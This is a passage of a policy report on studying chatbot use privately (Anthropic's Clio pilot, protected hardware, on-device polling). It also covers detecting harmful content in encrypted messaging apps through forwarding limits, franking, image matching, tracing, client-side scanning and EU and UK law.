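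This is a stronger promise than Anthropic's, because outsiders can check it without trusting the company's staff. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's limits in more detail. The hardware doesn't stop someone from learning something from the length of the encrypted data or how long a program runs. The system also assumes that the chip's manufacturer isn't working with Google. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as covering a user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as separate, so the guarantee covers a user only if the phone uploads on a suitable schedule. Google planned to fix this.

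Researchers regularly find new flaws in protected hardware, so Gascón and Raykova (2026) add a layer of cryptography in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. Each phone encrypts its numbers so that a server can add them up without decrypting them. Small groups of phones hold the hints needed to unlock the noisy total, and these hints can't unlock anything else. Even if the hardware failed, the server would never hold one person's data in readable form. Google plans to use the method to measure how well the safety features on Android phones work. The method currently handles only sums, so it can't write descriptions of clusters.

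Other companies keep the text on the user's device. To learn what people ask for when they create custom emoji with AI, Apple polls randomly chosen phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone reports whether a particular fragment has appeared in a request, but sometimes sends a random answer instead of the true one. Apple makes random answers frequent enough that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. For longer text, such as emails, Apple writes artificial messages on many subjects, sends numerical versions of them to phones, and learns which ones most resemble real emails.

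Apple presents the inability to discover rare requests as an advantage. This is right for emoji, but a researcher looking for the first signs of a new harm would want to find those rare requests. The analysis also has to run on a phone, and Cheu and colleagues point out that models small enough for this are less capable and can slow the device down.

For an ordinary chatbot, both approaches solve only part of the problem, because the provider already has the text. Protected hardware could stop analysts from seeing conversations, but it wouldn't remove the provider's logs. It would matter more where the chatbot itself runs in protected hardware. Cheu and colleagues cite systems of this kind from Meta and Apple, including one for AI tools in WhatsApp. If a company can't read what people ask such tools, noisy totals may be almost the only source of evidence on how people use them or are harmed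 by them.

Letting outsiders send questions to a provider is simpler, since the conversations stay where they are. Anthropic piloted this in 2026 with a laboratory at Stanford University, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Clio applied each group's questions to about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that in more than half the conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

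| Approach | Trial | Who can read the text | Main weakness for measuring harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside questions to a provider | Anthropic, 2026 | The provider | Small clusters disappear, and researchers can't check the sorting |
| Protected hardware | Google's Recorder, 2025 | Nobody outside the hardware, unless it has a flaw | A small model does the sorting, and nobody can check individual answers |
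| Users' devices | Apple's custom emoji | Only the user | Anything that fewer than hundreds of people share stays hidden |

### Who chooses the questions and checks the answers

The most serious criticism of company statistics is that the company chooses the questions and nobody outside can check the answers. These privacy techniques were not designed to solve that problem, and a provider could use them to publish statistics that protect users but avoid embarrassing subjects.

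Anthropic's pilot partly answers the complaint about questions. The agreements let the groups publish findings that Anthropic wouldn't like, and allowed it to review them only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But Anthropic paid for the analysis and chose the groups, mostly because it lacked their expertise and already knew them. The pilot left out business customers. Anthropic also withheld or edited clusters containing about 3% to 4% of the conversations, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards, and it told the researchers why. These conditions are reasonable for a trial, but a critic of the company had no right to take part.

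Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it, which made the pilot slow and would make a larger one expensive. Differential privacy could help, because with a formal guarantee a provider wouldn't have to read each question for hidden attempts to expose someone. Cheu and colleagues point out that even a question designed to single out one phone's data would reveal almost nothing about it. But every answer uses up some of the privacy limit. If ten teams each study the same conversations with an ε of 1, the total ε is 10. Someone would have to ration the questions, and if the provider did, its choice of which to answer would matter even more than it does now.

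Checking the answers is harder. Anthropic found that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Its staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could test their questions only on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and some that worked on its more casual material failed on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one set of answers from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that a question was badly phrased. Google's protected hardware wouldn't have caught such an error, because it can prove which program sorted a transcript but not whether the program labelled it correctly.

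An auditor could measure these errors without reading anyone's private conversations by planting conversations with known labels in the sample. Rare harms would require many planted conversations, because even a tiny rate of false alarms distorts the estimate. To be reasonably sure that software wrongly flags no more than one in 10,000 unaffected users, an auditor would need about 30,000 conversations from unaffected people and no false alarms. Users in four countries have donated enough ChatGPT conversations to researchers for this, provided the donors agree to the new use. It would be much harder to find enough genuine cases of psychosis to measure how many the software misses.

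Privacy audits are further along. In 2026 Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's published results. The team identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic's remedy is to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will also hide more of the rare patterns that might interest outside researchers.

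That audit tested only the threats that Anthropic had listed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a copy of Clio and invented medical conversations to show that several layers of protection can still leak a person's details if none of them has a formal guarantee. They argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, particularly now that outside researchers are involved. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack too difficult to be worth the effort. Even if that is true today, Anthropic plans to publish more of this material, and it can't withdraw data once others have copied it. Auditors should therefore assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. Before each release, they could also run *CanaryBench* (2026), a stress test for private details that slip into published cluster descriptions.

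*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, proposed a broader arrangement before any of these trials. It recommends that companies ask outside experts what their transparency reports should contain, and that they develop ways to share chat logs through differential privacy or "clean rooms", which resemble the secure environments that EU regulators can require. It also recommends that lawmakers let companies test such methods. A clean room would let researchers read a sample of conversations and correct a badly worded question, which wasn't possible in Anthropic's pilot, but strangers would be reading what those users wrote.

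## Detecting and reporting content inside encrypted apps

The company behind an encrypted messaging app can't read users' messages, but the app on each phone can, because it must decrypt them to display them. Governments, researchers and messaging companies have proposed using the app to limit, report or detect harmful content. The table starts with the designs that examine the least of a conversation without a member asking.

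| Design | What leaves the phone | What researchers could count |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding labels and limits | A forwarding count, attached to the message | Widely forwarded messages |
| Message franking | A code with each message, and the message itself if a recipient reports it | Verified reports |
| Matching images against fact checks | Nothing, unless the company adds a counter | Appearances of known false images |
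| Message tracing | A record that can lead back to the first sender | Forwarding chains, though governments want tracing for police work |
| Client-side scanning with reporting | Whatever the software flags | Flags, many of them possibly wrong |

### Forwarding labels and limits

WhatsApp lets a user forward a message to at most five chats at once. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated the effect of this limit on public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, linking groups that shared a member. In each run, one random user posted a message to as many groups as the limit allowed, and everyone in those groups had a fixed chance of forwarding it in turn. Compared with the original limit of 256 chats, a limit of five slowed the spread about tenfold, and sometimes up to a hundredfold. Messages with a high enough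 chance of being forwarded still reached almost everyone.

The delay matters because about 80% of the images that appeared in at least two groups stopped circulating within two days, so a slower image may lose people's interest before it has gone far. But the simulation dates from when a group could have only 256 members, and WhatsApp has since raised the maximum to 1,024. Five full groups now hold 5,120 people, as many as a user could reach at once under an earlier limit of 20 groups.

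In April 2020 WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limits, letting users forward messages labelled "forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time. It soon reported that the number of such messages had fallen by 70%, so the company can evidently count them without reading them. Publishing daily totals for each country would barely reduce users' privacy, and researchers could use them to look for sudden rises before an election, though not to learn what the messages were about.

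### Reports that the company can verify

When a user reports an encrypted message, the phone sends the company a decrypted copy. The company never saw the original, and anyone could type a threat and attribute it to somebody else. Facebook introduced message franking in 2016 to solve this problem in Messenger's encrypted chats. If Ana sends Ben a message, it works as follows:

1. Ana's phone picks a random key and combines it with the message to compute a short code. Nobody can work out the message from the code, or find a second message that fits it.
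2. The phone puts the key inside the encrypted message and the code outside, where the company's server can see it.
3. The server uses a secret key of its own to compute a second code, which covers the first code, the sender, the recipient and the time. It passes everything on to Ben.
4. Ben's phone decrypts the message, recomputes Ana's code and rejects the message if the two don't match.
5. If Ben reports the message, his phone sends the company the message, Ana's key and both codes. If the codes are right, Ana's account sent exactly that message.

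The company learns nothing about a message's content until Ben reports it. But the details are easy to get wrong. In 2018 cryptographers showed that someone could send an abusive image through Messenger that would not appear in the recipient's report, and Facebook had to change its system. The basic design also requires the server to know who sent each message, and Signal tries to avoid having that information.

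Franking could make reports more useful as evidence. Operators like those who claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo could still report harmless messages, but they couldn't report invented ones. A company could publish the number of verified reports by type and let researchers study messages that users agreed to share. But like tips to a tipline, reports come only from people who object to a message, so someone who mistakes a chatbot for a friend has no reason to report it.

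### Matching images against fact checks

*Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) describes how WhatsApp could warn users about images that fact-checkers have already found to be false, without weakening its encryption. WhatsApp would send every phone a list of digital fingerprints of these images. When a user tried to send an image, the app would check its fingerprint against the list and, if it found a match, could show a warning or block the message. Near copies, such as cropped images or images with a few words added, would also match. The recipient's phone would repeat the check after decrypting the image.

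To estimate the possible benefit, Reis and colleagues looked for fact-checked images in more than 400 public political groups in Brazil and 4,200 in India around the elections of 2018 and 2019. In the Brazilian groups, people shared 135 false images 2,209 times, and 40.7% of these shares came after a fact-checker had published a correction. In the Indian groups, people shared 205 false images 2,944 times, 82.2% of them after a correction. One image accounts for 1,089 of the Indian shares that came after a correction, and without it the figure is 71.7%.

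These percentages are the most that warnings could have prevented, since some people would have ignored the warnings. The percentages also apply only to images that fact-checkers had covered, which made up less than 0.4% of the 810,000 images shared in the Indian groups. Nobody knows how many of the others were false. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) gives a lower estimate for the same Indian election. If the list had come from what users sent to a tipline, matching on the phone could have identified up to 40% of the shares of misinformation in public groups.

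Matching would probably work less well against AI-generated images, because an operator can make a different picture of the same invented event for every group, and none of them would match an image on the list.

In the basic design, no information about a match leaves the phone. But Reis and colleagues suggest that Facebook, which owned WhatsApp, could optionally count matches and collect statistics on users who repeatedly send false images. A count would show researchers how often a known false picture passes through private chats. With the noise that differential privacy requires, the company could count matches without knowing which phones had found them. Identifying repeat senders would be more intrusive, because the app would report individual users to the company.

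The Partnership for Information and Democracy considers matching compatible with end-to-end encryption only if nobody outside the conversation learns anything new. Under this rule, even an anonymous counter would be hard to justify. As of March 2026, nobody had tested or introduced such a system for misinformation. The Partnership advises companies to support research before they build one, perhaps starting with an optional plug-in.

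### Tracing a message to its first sender

Some governments want to know who started a rumour. India's IT Rules of 2021 require large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message if a court or other competent authority orders it. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that these orders can be made only for serious offences, and only if no less intrusive method would work. The service doesn't have to disclose the contents of any message.

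But a company can't know in advance which message a court will ask about, so it has to be able to trace all of them. One way is to store a fingerprint of every message beside the account that first sent it. Police with a copy of a message could then find the account, but anyone else with access to the records could also check whether a leaked document had been sent on WhatsApp and who sent it first. The result may also be misleading. If Ramesh copies a rumour from X into a village group, he is recorded as its first sender on WhatsApp. If someone else changes a comma, the fingerprint changes and that person is recorded as the first sender of a new message.

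In 2019, cryptographers at Cornell University published a design that exposes less. Each forwarded message carries an encrypted pointer to the one before it, and the company can follow the pointers back only after a recipient reports the message. Someone who forwarded the message in confidence can still end up in a police file.

Tracing could show how a message travels from group to group, which researchers of viral messages in Uttar Pradesh could only estimate from timing. However, it would record who passed what to whom, which is among the most sensitive information a messaging app can hold. WhatsApp challenged the Indian rule in court in 2021, and in 2024 it told the judges it would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

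A proposal in Brazil would instead have required companies to retain metadata. Its sponsors withdrew it after civil society groups campaigned against it, partly out of concern that a later government with less respect for the law would inherit the records.

### Client-side scanning and its errors

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. The matching system that Reis and colleagues proposed is a mild form. The political dispute is about systems, mainly intended to detect images of child sexual abuse, that also report what they find to the company or the police.

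Apple came closest to introducing a system that scans content on users' devices. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple's staff would have been able to view the matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them. After protests from privacy groups and security researchers, Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

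Scanning can produce many false accusations because the targets are so rare. According to a figure from 2017, WhatsApp users send 4.5 billion images a day. Suppose that one in a million is illegal, or 4,500 a day, and that the software recognises 90% of these. It then makes 4,050 correct flags. The number of wrong flags depends on how often it mistakes a legal image for an illegal one:

| Legal images wrongly flagged | Wrong flags a day | Share of all flags that are correct |
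|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45 million | 0.009% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 450,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 450 | 90% |

The kind of software therefore matters. Matching pictures against a list of known abuse images can have a very low error rate, at least when nobody is trying to cause errors. Software that tries to detect new abuse images, or adults grooming children, makes far more mistakes.

A company can also wait for several matches before it acts, as Apple planned. If the error rate is 1 in 10,000 and a person sends 1,000 legal images a year, the chance of at least one wrong flag is almost 10%. The chance of three or more is about 1 in 6,500 if the errors are independent. They may not be, because someone with 50 similar holiday photos could trigger the same error repeatedly. A company that waits for three matches would also miss an offender who sends only one or two images.

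The number of flags would be a poor measure of how many illegal images people send, even if the company published it. In the middle row of the table, if the number of illegal images doubled, the total number of flags would rise by less than 1%. Researchers would hardly notice the change unless they could check a large sample of flags by hand, which would mean looking at private photos.

### Child protection and privacy

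Child protection groups point out that encryption has already made abuse harder to detect. Every time someone shares an abuse image, it harms the child in it again, and on unencrypted services companies can find known images automatically. Meta gave up that ability in Messenger when it made encryption the default there at the end of 2023. The US clearing house for reports of online child sexual exploitation received 20.5 million in 2024, down from 36.2 million the year before. Part of the drop came from a new way of bundling related reports, so the total doesn't show how much abuse went undetected.

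The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says that matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. A coalition quoted by Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, wants a permanent legal basis for companies to search for every form of abuse, including grooming. Police and security officials add that encryption can keep evidence from them even when they have a warrant. Supporters also see scanning as a compromise because the police would receive only what the software flagged, while a master key would open every conversation.

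Cryptographers reply that scanning defeats the purpose of encryption even if the message travels encrypted. In a 2021 paper, a group of them described scanning as bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists had signed an open letter against the EU's plans, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They argue that fingerprint matching is "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", and that attackers could manipulate it to incriminate innocent people. They warn that an error rate of a few per cent would expose the private data of millions of people.

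That last warning applies much more to software that looks for new images or grooming than to software that matches known images. For known images, the harder problem is control of the list. Outsiders can't inspect a collection of illegal images to check that it contains nothing else, and the same software could match photos against pictures of a banned demonstration. Supporters answer that a law can limit the list to images of child abuse. Opponents don't trust every future government, or every country where the app is available, to respect that limit.

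Because of the same limit, scanning would do little for researchers who study AI. No current European or British proposal would have apps search private messages for covert propaganda or signs of delusion, and opponents fear that scanning could be extended to such subjects.

### The law in the EU and the UK

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which critics soon named "Chat Control", covered encrypted messages. In 2023 the European Parliament took the position that authorities should be able to order searches only with a judge's approval, for a limited time and as a last resort. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position in November 2025 that favored letting companies search voluntarily. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* ("Chat Control talks enter decisive phase"),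 sums up the conflict as a choice between letting companies scan everyone and making them scan suspects.

While they negotiate, a temporary law allows companies to search messages voluntarily. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the EU renewed it in July. The law excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently use it.

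At least nine member states want the permanent law to let companies look for known abuse images, new ones and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. In the talks, Spain's representative pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that civil society groups had found on TikTok. This is a strong argument for searching open platforms but has little bearing on encrypted chats.

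In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the rules on voluntary searches, but that agreement is now in doubt. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* ("Civil society warns of expanded surveillance"), describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on users' devices. Its president argues that mass surveillance without suspicion doesn't become compatible with the rule of law just because companies do it voluntarily.

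National ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, though it is far from certain that they will. If they fail, the temporary law will stay in force until April 2028 and will still not cover encrypted messages.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom to order a service to use "accredited technology" to find terrorist content and child abuse material. For child abuse material, the order can cover private messages. Ofcom must first be satisfied that the order is necessary and proportionate. WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave the country while Parliament debated the bill, and a minister then assured the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue an order only where it was technically feasible. The power remained in the Act, and in March 2026 the Partnership for Information and Democracy still described the Act as leaving open the possibility of client-side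 scanning. Australia's industry standard includes a similar condition in its text, requiring services to detect known material only where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable.

A company can also avoid the question by giving up encryption. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would withdraw optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages on 8 May, saying that few people used it. Meta can now read messages that it couldn't read before, so it can search them for abuse, and governments can demand them. Outside researchers gain little, because the messages are still private.

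### AI features in encrypted apps

AI features that run on a company's servers can send messages out of an encrypted chat without a government order. If one member of a 30-person group asks the app to summarise 200 unread messages, the server also receives what the other 29 people wrote, though none of them agreed to this. The Partnership warns that such features might break the encryption, especially if the company uses the messages to train its models.

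In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, the system WhatsApp uses for message summaries and writing suggestions. It handles requests in protected hardware of the kind Google used to analyse transcripts. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from Meta, and the system is designed not to keep messages after it has replied. Users have to switch the features on. Apple has a comparable system for AI requests that an iPhone can't handle by itself. These safeguards are much stronger than a promise not to read messages, but they depend on the hardware having no serious flaw, and they don't cover questions that people put directly to Meta's assistant.

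WhatsApp has also added a setting, Advanced Chat Privacy, that stops members of a chat from exporting it, automatically saving its media, or using its messages for AI features. The setting protects people from others in their group, but it also obstructs researchers who join public groups, such as political ones, and export the messages.

Signal has no official AI chatbot, but an AI feature elsewhere on the device can reach its messages. In 2025 Signal made its Windows app block screenshots by default, after Microsoft developed Recall, a feature that regularly captures the screen so users can search what they have seen.

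### Regulating features instead of whole services

Most laws treat a messaging app as one kind of service, although the same app may contain a private chat, a channel with a million followers and an AI assistant. The Forum on Information and Democracy, which drafted the Partnership's March 2026 report with New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes setting legal duties for each feature instead. The report's recommendations don't bind the Partnership's 57 member states. The EU has already moved in this direction by designating only the Channels feature of WhatsApp under the Digital Services Act.

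Under the Forum's proposal, regulators would judge how public a feature is by the size of its audience, whether strangers can find it, whether it is encrypted, who controls access and how easily people can pass its content on. A duty to search for illegal content and report it to third parties would apply only to unencrypted features. The Forum also warns against vague requirements to use "reasonable methods", because companies can't tell what these would mean for encrypted chats. In public spaces, companies would have to give researchers detailed data on how far particular messages spread.

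The Forum also asks companies to separate private conversations from channels and large groups, possibly into different apps. Companies would keep AI features out of encrypted chats and get the user's consent for them elsewhere. They would also limit how many accounts one device can run (Signal allows one) to make it harder for a single operator to pose as dozens of people.

The Forum's most contentious advice is to limit the size of encrypted groups, because it thinks people can't expect much privacy among 1,000 members. This is true of a political party's supporters' group with a public link, but a union or a network of dissidents may also have 1,000 members, and they may need protection from their employer or the state more than from one another. The Forum's own criteria distinguish between these groups, since the second kind would be hard to find and closed to strangers, but a simple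 limit on size would treat them the same.

A size limit would also be easy to evade. If the law treated encrypted groups of up to 200 people as private, an operator could link 100 of them in a single WhatsApp community and reach 20,000 people without any group exceeding the limit. Regulators could count linked groups together, but an operator who kept the groups separate would still appear to be running 100 private conversations.
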